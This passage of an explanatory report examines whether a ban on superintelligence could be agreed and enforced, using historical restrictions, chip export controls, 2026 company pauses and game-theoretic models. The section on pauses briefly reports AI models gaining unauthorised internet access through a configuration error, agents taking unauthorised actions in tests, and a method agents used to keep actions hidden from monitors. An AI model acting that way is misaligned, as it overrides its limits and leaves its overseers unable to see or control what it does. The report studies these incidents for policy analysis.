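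Another objection is that a model can perform better without further training by using more computation on each answer. A cap on training doesn't limit this, and the draft leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues see the improvement from this extra computation as an early sign that AI may come to depend less on large training runs, and as a reason to act soon. They wrote in 2025 that it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. This is less convincing now that Anthropic credits Claude with leading 26% of its AI research. The draft would let inspectors check what models are asked to do for forbidden research, but Scher and colleagues don't know how hard that would be.

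Researchers might also find a kind of AI that needs far less compute than today's neural networks. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not survive such a discovery. Their draft lets the technical body extend the research limits to other approaches that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, and in the commentary they mention connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, as a candidate. Such an extension could cover brain emulation, which a compute cap would miss, but it would also subject part of neuroscience to the same inspections.

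The strongest reason for reluctance may be the effect on science, because governments would read researchers' code, question them about their work and could punish them for pursuing an idea. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to prevent superintelligence and hope to keep the effects outside AI negligible. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programmes fairly safe from such misuse, but thinks more intrusive methods would need very careful safeguards.

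Scher and colleagues also argue that building superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny than banning it, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They propose narrow legal powers, shared control and openness about how governments use those powers. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how likely superintelligence is without a treaty. If it is only a few years away, monitoring some thousands of researchers could be the smaller danger, but if current methods never lead to it, governments would have taken on these powers needlessly.

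## What happened when technologies were restricted

Nobody has yet tried to enforce an international cap on computing, so the closest evidence comes from attempts to restrict nuclear weapons, biological weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and genetic engineering. Some of these restrictions worked better than most people expected, but a founding member of one treaty secretly violated it for well over a decade.

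### Nuclear weapons

The attempt that most resembles a ban on superintelligence failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that the United Nations create an authority to own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. No country could build a bomb, and inspectors would look for any that tried. Permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over punishments. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only once the system was working.

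The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union already had its own bomb project, helped by spies in the American one, and tested a bomb in August 1949. Historians still argue about whether the two governments could have agreed on any terms.

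A ban on superintelligence would avoid one of Baruch's problems, because no country has a superintelligence to give up. But the leading country would still have to trust inspectors to detect violations by its rival, and the rival would have to accept inspection while it was behind. The draft AI agreement would give the United States and China vetoes of the kind Baruch wanted to remove.

Governments later settled for limiting the number of nuclear powers. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them then, and nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. Other members promise not to build any and accept inspections of their nuclear material, and in return they can get help with civil nuclear power.

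Kennedy was wrong even though many governments were interested in nuclear weapons. States have started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, depending on how one counts, and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialised equipment that suppliers can withhold and inspectors can look for, though inspectors don't always find it. Iraq hid a large enrichment programme from regular inspections until the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, while India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

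The treaty was only partly responsible. Many countries relied on American protection, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. RWTH Aachen University's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* also warns against the simple story that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded world leaders to stop the weapons from spreading.

The record shows that confident forecasts of rapid spread can be badly wrong. It is less encouraging about preventing superintelligence, because five extra nuclear powers since 1963 counts as a good result, while a single superintelligence would mean that the ban had failed.

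### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans its members from developing, making or keeping germ weapons. It allows work on the same microbes for medicine and defence. The United States had already ended its own offensive programme in 1969, partly because officials thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The treaty did not set up inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

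The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the site, but Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

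Such cheating is hard to see, according to the defence policy magazine War on the Rocks, because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or weapons, whereas a missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise. The convention still has no permanent verification system, and negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001. This is not unusual, since nearly 40% of all arms-control agreements have no oversight at all, according to Uppsala University (2026).

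Data centres are easier to find than fermenters, but inspectors inside one would face a similar problem, because the same chips can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one. The Soviet case also gives reason for caution about relying on whistleblowers, whom Scher expects to be among the best defences against a secret AI project. Biopreparat employed far more people than such a project would need, yet its first senior defector left about sixteen years after it was founded. But the Soviet police state punished anyone who talked, so the same secret would probably be harder to keep in a democracy.

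### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, because they damage the ozone layer, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Later amendments ended almost all production in rich countries by 1996 and gave poorer countries until 2010, with money to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, partly because members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

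CFCs were lucrative, and producers resisted early regulation. But DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986 and later sold the replacements. Customers did not much care which gas their refrigerators used, as long as they stayed cold.

Scientists can detect breaches of a ban on gases such as CFC-11 by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, they traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply soon afterwards. The rise went unreported for about six years, but scientists could detect it without permission to inspect factories. AI training runs couldn't be detected this way because they leave no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

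### Genetic engineering and human reproduction

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses into them. The signers were largely the same people who wanted to do these experiments. They had no inspectors or legal power, but few laboratories had the necessary skills, and the researchers knew one another.

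No one is known to have broken the moratorium. After about seven months, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules graded by risk, and the US government made similar rules a condition of its research grants in 1976. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) notes that the later guidelines still prohibited certain experiments. Regulators relaxed the guidelines as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, so the pause did little to set the field back, which is probably one reason people kept to it.

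Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. After Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, many countries made it a crime to clone a person. The UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding, and the United States has no federal ban, yet there is no verified case of a cloned human. But demand is weak, because animal cloning often fails or produces sick offspring, and infertile couples have other treatments.

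Restrictions on editing the genes of embryos, which changes all their descendants too, have a less perfect record. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese rules forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but set no specific criminal penalty. A journalist found the registration of He's trial just before the announcement, after the twins had been born. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. A third edited child was born in 2019, and nobody has since confirmed another.

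Punishing He Jiankui may well have discouraged others, but it could not undo what he had done. That limitation matters more for superintelligence because, if supporters of a ban are right about the danger, a single violation could leave no court able to punish anyone.

### How superintelligence compares

The table compares these technologies with superintelligence. The nuclear column covers both the Baruch Plan, which was meant to prevent nuclear weapons, and the later treaty, which was meant to limit them.

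| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Cloning and embryo editing | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | very high | doubtful | low | unclear | very low | possibly decisive |
| Commercial value | none, but high for nuclear power | none, but high for biotechnology | high | unclear, later high | small so far | possibly enormous |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | often | rarely | yes, from air samples | only through colleagues | usually after a birth | large sites yes, small sites and research poorly |
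| Scarce input | enriched uranium or plutonium | none | a few large producers | rare skills | human eggs and rare skills | AI chips, for now |
| Substitutes | an ally's protection | other weapons | other gases | safer experiments | fertility treatment, embryo tests | weaker or specialised AI |
| Aim | prevent, then limit | prevent | limit, then end | pause | prevent | prevent |

People dispute several entries in the last column, especially the value of superintelligence. President Trump describes AI as a race that one country will win. Grace argues that if a superintelligence would very probably destroy its builders, it is worthless to them, and they would build it only by mistake. On her view, persuading governments of the danger would achieve much of what a treaty would. But a government that expects to control a superintelligence will see it as the most valuable weapon ever made.

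*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, from the Washington research institute CNAS, examines how desirable and how feasible past agreements were. Desirability depends largely on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people think it is. By this measure, a ban on superintelligence would have little appeal unless leaders fear the technology more than they want it.

Researchers also disagree about the nuclear comparison. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological security and from export controls. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) reports that others see nuclear analogies as a distraction from what is new about AI, and points out that several nuclear treaties have collapsed. One difference is that better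 algorithms make a cap on compute less effective, whereas a bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium.

The aim in the last row matters too. CFC rules could tolerate some cheating, because the damage depended on the total amount of gas.

In these cases, a restriction's success seems to have depended more on how much people wanted the technology than on how easily they could be caught using it. Cloning bans have lasted even though violations are hard to detect, while the Baruch Plan failed even though it called for inspectors everywhere. But these are a few famous cases, not a random sample.

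### What lists of restraint can and cannot establish

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and much medical research. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says that many need further study.

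Such lists can easily miss cases. A weapon that nobody built leaves few records and is easier to forget than one that armies used. The physicist Edward Teller had plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built and few people have heard of it. Even when records survive, a later observer may decide that an abandoned project would never have worked, and overlook the caution that stopped it.

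The opposite error is to count a technology as restrained when there was little demand for it. Electric cars competed well with petrol cars in the United States around 1900 and then disappeared. Some accounts blame a feeling that petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Secret violations can also look like restraint. A list of restrained technologies made in 1985 might have included biological weapons in the Soviet Union, which was developing them in secret.

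AI Impacts uses a stricter definition to try to exclude the unwanted technologies. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could expect substantial value and held back because of harm to others. Its collection *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), which it values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes the project's studies of nuclear power and of trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

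Even a good list of successful restrictions is not enough to estimate the odds that a new ban will work, because that also requires a count of failed attempts, which nobody has collected with the same care. The lists do show that people don't always build whatever is profitable.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping an existing one from spreading, because copying needs less skill and the benefits are already clear. It also argues that countries that ignore international rules are usually poor places to innovate. Both points favour banning superintelligence before it exists. But the Soviet Union secretly made real advances in biological weapons, and China is already a leading developer of AI. Restraint has also been easier for technologies that needed years of work before they made any money, whereas AI companies make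 money from each new model on the way to superintelligence.

### American export controls on chips

The United States has restricted China's access to AI compute since October 2022, when it stopped companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. It also restricted sales of chip-making equipment. The aim was to hold back China, mainly for military reasons, rather than to stop AI development.

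Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which matched the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The United States banned exports of that chip to China too in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was about 15% as fast as the H100. The rules loosened considerably after three years, when Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, essentially an H100 with more memory.

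Chinese companies also stockpiled chips before the bans, rented foreign data centres and bought from smugglers. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Huawei obtained parts for its own AI chips from TSMC through another company, despite the controls.

Chinese developers still have much less compute than American ones, although the controls did not cut them off from AI chips. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%, though Chinese owners may disclose less. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips to train DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The model's published size and training data imply that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The American model Grok 4,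 released seven months later, took about 150 times as much. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The gap in ability is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models of any kind. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of about seven months since 2023. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei is not a neutral judge, because he supports export controls and competes with the Chinese developers.

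A large shortage of chips can cause only a short delay. Suppose two developers use the same algorithms, one has a tenth of the other's compute, and effective compute grows 15× a year (5× from physical compute and 3× from algorithms). The developer with less compute reaches any given level of effective compute log(10) ÷ log(15) years later, which is about ten months. If algorithms contribute 10× a year instead of 3×, the delay is about seven months. Both results are close to the reported lag.

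That match does not show that the controls caused the lag, because nobody knows how far behind China would have been without them. American companies already led in 2022 and have raised more money, which could also explain the lag. Other factors shorten it regardless of chip sales. Researchers publish many of their methods, developers can train their models on a stronger model's answers, and American companies sometimes hold models back. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In a comparison of public models, that delay would look like Chinese progress.

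The controls may have hurt China in ways that don't show up when comparing the best models. A company short of chips can train one excellent model but be unable to serve many customers or run many experiments. The controls also gave Chinese buyers a reason to support Huawei, which could weaken any later agreement that relies on a few foreign suppliers. This evidence suggests that restricting compute can delay rivals by months while they keep building, but it doesn't show what would happen if everyone stopped.

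### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in 2026. Most pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns mainly by predicting text.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
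| OpenAI | reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | two weeks, in the summer | resumed |
| OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | until 28 August | resumed |
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | resumed |
| Anthropic | some higher-risk reinforcement learning | several weeks, in the summer | described as temporary |
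| Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks, from November to January | still delayed |
| Anthropic | general release of some newer models | no fixed end | still on hold |

OpenAI's first pauses followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then let work resume case by case. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and this added cost will continue after the pauses end.

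In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used compression program. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before restarting on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The two groups had not verified OpenAI's repairs by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

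Anthropic's summer pause also followed unauthorised actions by its agents during tests, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

The pretraining delay is different because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities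 in its internal systems.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as his own company's wait. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

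Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when the work starts. But it accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share-sale filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, so the pause did not stop the products that earn money now.

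These pauses show that leading companies can stop expensive work at short notice and survive commercially. They are weak evidence about a ban because each company chose what to stop, decided when it was safe to resume and kept most of its other work going. Six weeks is also a short time, even at the field's recent pace. The training compute of leading models grows by about 20% in six weeks, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 1.6 points.

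In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does not present the delay as a step towards a ban. Lifland replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country will not be enough.

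## Whether states would agree, and what delay would do

In 1997 Bostrom doubted that a ban on superintelligence could be "reached and successfully implemented". Each step towards superintelligence would bring better medicines, military advantages and relief from dull or dangerous work, and he thought these rewards would easily overcome any resistance until AI reached human level. Opposition might grow after that if people came to see the machines as a threat to human survival.

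Bostrom still expected someone to build superintelligence. He thought nobody would have much reason to stop builders who could guarantee that it was harmless. Without that guarantee, some people would still want it too much to accept a ban, and others might not mind machines gradually replacing humans. He was predicting how people would weigh reward against fear, but he gave no measurements of either.

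### Joy, Kurzweil and the completion conjecture

Three years later Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for the kind of ban that Bostrom doubted. His Wired essay (2000) proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. He worried most about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules), because their products might copy themselves out of control. He rejected defensive shields, which he thought would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.

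Joy was encouraged by the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He acknowledged that his proposal would be harder to enforce, because companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary customers, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also feared that an arms race would be very hard to stop once it began. His example is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme after the Americans stopped theirs.

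Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real but thought broad relinquishment would fail. Nanotechnology came from many separate projects to make things smaller, so there was no single programme to close. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. Giving up technological progress would also be "economic suicide" for any person, company or country, and would deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases.

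Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers could agree, for example, never to build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. The American bill's ban on AI that builds better AI without people is similarly narrow. Kurzweil also pointed out that defences against computer viruses had kept the damage to less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers. But engineers learned to stop viruses by surviving many attacks, and they might not get a second attempt if they lost control of a superintelligence.

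Another reply to Joy, the philosopher Max More's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and enforced relinquishment a dystopia. More argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are frightening and relatively easy to detect. But far fewer countries have them than President Kennedy feared, so the example supports a weaker conclusion than More drew.

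Bostrom later proposed a more general claim, the technological completion conjecture, in works including *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, it holds that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development continues. The conjecture implies that someone will eventually build superintelligence if it is physically possible.

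The conjecture gives no date, so a ban that lasted a century would be consistent with it. It also doesn't prove that a permanent ban must fail. A world that kept doing science but never built superintelligence would be a counterexample, and the two sides dispute whether such a world is possible. Bostrom now worries that a temporary ban could become permanent.

### A model of an AI race

Kurzweil's phrase "economic suicide" describes what happens to a country that stops while others continue. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this kind of competition as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score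 wins.

The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's level of safety. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none gains by changing its choice alone, when these effects balance:

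**s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, more teams or more hostility means less safety. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ set to 2, which means the best possible capability counts twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Hostility | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
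|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. Extra teams don't always increase the risk, and can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak, reckless team.

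This result creates a problem for inspections. Governments need to know what their rivals are doing before they will trust a ban, but if the ban collapses, the same knowledge could make the race that follows more dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty could leak sensitive information. The model is too simple to show how serious the problem would be, since every team in it is equally hostile and none can decide to stop.

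### When governments would stop together

The race model can also include the option of stopping. Suppose two governments each decide whether to build a superintelligence, and both value a world without one at 0.6 on the same scale. Hostility is 0.8, so a rival's success is worth 0.2. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and haste increases the risk of disaster. The table shows the expected value for one government under two invented levels of risk.

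| What the governments do | Risk is 20% for one builder, 40% in a race | Risk is 50% for one builder, 70% in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It builds alone | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both build | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Only its rival builds | 0.16 | 0.10 |

At the lower risk, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. Trust doesn't solve this, because a government would still gain 0.2 by cheating even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. A treaty would need to remove that gain. If inspectors catch half of all cheaters, the punishment must lower a cheater's payoff by more than 0.4.

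At the higher risk, a government that expects its rival to stop also wants to stop, since building alone is worth only 0.50. But if it expects the rival to build, it prefers to build too. This is an assurance problem, in which both governments want to cooperate but each needs enough confidence that the other will. With these numbers, a government should stop if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that its rival will stop. Inspections can help even without punishments, because they raise that confidence.

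The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance problem when the risk to a lone builder exceeds 40%, which is the difference in value between a successful superintelligence (1) and the world without one (0.6). For a government that valued the present world at 0.95, the change would come at a risk of only 5%. If hostility is much lower, there may be no problem to solve, because staying out can be the better choice even if the rival builds. At the higher risk and a hostility of 0.2, for example, staying out is then worth 0.40 and joining the race is worth 0.27.

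These results depend on the risk governments perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Both governments also have to believe the risk is high, because if one fears disaster and the other expects to win, the second will keep building and the first may join it. Scher and colleagues say that company leaders who fear a catastrophe face a collective action problem, and report that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because it would happen without him. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong. In the example, a government that accepted this estimate would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

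### A ban by one country

If governments can't agree, one could stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, which roughly fits the measured gaps between the two countries' models. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably match today's most advanced models in a couple of years. Neither figure is a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive, since nobody knows how far today's models are from it.

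The delay could be longer than six months if Chinese developers depend on American models to train their own, and shorter if American researchers and money moved abroad. After the delay, a continuing American ban would mainly change who built superintelligence.

The race model shows why a lead helps safety. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by hostility, up to 1. At a hostility of 1, a team with a lead of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the risk is 20%. If a poorly timed pause cut its lead to 0.2 and it then rejoined the race, its safety level would fall to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 80%. A leader can instead use its lead to take precautions before it releases a dangerous system.

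Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a pause by the leader alone a relatively attractive kind of pause. It needs no international inspectors, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the current lead is only a few months and that it is unclear who has it. A country that stops now would use up those months before anyone has the system that most needs testing.

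### Models of what delay is worth

A ban that delayed superintelligence might do more harm than good, depending on how much it reduced the risk of extinction. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) compares delay with extinction, counting all possible future people equally. Civilisation could spread through space and last for billions of years, so each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would lose all of them. If the good future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

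Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive today and reaches a very different answer. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that success would lower their yearly death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is to build superintelligence now or never, building it increases life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

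Governments can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. If everyone faces a yearly death rate m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it, and the initial risk p₀ falls at a continuous rate r, the delay that gives people the most expected years is:

**delay = ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ r**

A negative result means that building immediately is best. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is about 9 years if the risk falls by 10% each year, 4 years if it falls by 50% and less than 2 years if it falls by 90%. With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is only eight months if the risk falls by 10% each year, and no delay is justified if it falls by 5%.

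If the risk is 20%, building now gives each person an expected 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120, years of life. Waiting a year reduces this by about 28 years, because 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. The survivors gain the year they lived while waiting, so the net loss is about 27 years per person. Each percentage point cut from the risk adds almost 14 years, so safety work makes up for the loss if it lowers the risk by about 2 points, from 20% to 18%.

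| Change from the example | Fall in risk needed to justify one year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Initial risk is 5% | 2.3 |
| Initial risk is 50% | 1.2 |
| Success leaves people 60 years instead of 1,400 | 0.3 |
| People have 10 years left instead of 40 | 8.3 |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of waiting | 1.4 |
| The same discount, but life after success is twice as good | 2.9 |
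| All future generations count, and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 0.08 |

The choice of whose lives to count matters far more than most of the other inputs. The last row also depends on the danger that something else could destroy civilisation during the delay, which the ten-million-year figure leaves out. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this danger against the risk from superintelligence and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more, which worried Binder.

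Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress before human-level AI exists, then a burst once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore recommends developing AI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, the best policy is to speed up development now. When he adds safety tests, the best policy is to base the length of the pause on their results.

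However, this plan works only if developers can stop at the right moment. In a close race, no company could risk waiting, and if human-level AI led to superintelligence within a year, governments would need an agreement ready beforehand. A ban before human-level AI avoids that problem, but it delays superintelligence when, on Bostrom's assumptions, each year of waiting adds less safety than it would later.

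The economist Charles Jones modeled a different trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where AI increases growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. In the simplest version, society should stop using AI when the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption, reaches the yearly growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that happens when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

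In Jones's model, if a year of life is now worth six years' consumption and each doubling of income is equally valuable, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%, because people who are already comfortable have less reason to risk their lives for more wealth. Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk rises greatly in this model if AI also reduces mortality.

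Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's 2026 paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation leaves out almost all moral and practical problems, yet people will quote it to support acceleration. The reply was that concern for people alive today can be one part of a broader moral view, so it is useful to know what that part implies. Bostrom says in his introduction to the paper's online version that he left the analysis of extinction risk for future work and might never do it.

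Maximising average life expectancy is also an odd way to judge a gamble that could kill everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He therefore includes some risk aversion, but it lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%. Many people would still refuse a gamble with those odds, which suggests that they care about more than their own expected years or doubt the promised 1,400.

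### A jump when the ban ends

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. One is that chips and algorithms could keep improving while nobody is allowed to train advanced AI. When the ban ended, developers could make several years' progress very quickly, and society would have had no chance to learn from the systems in between.

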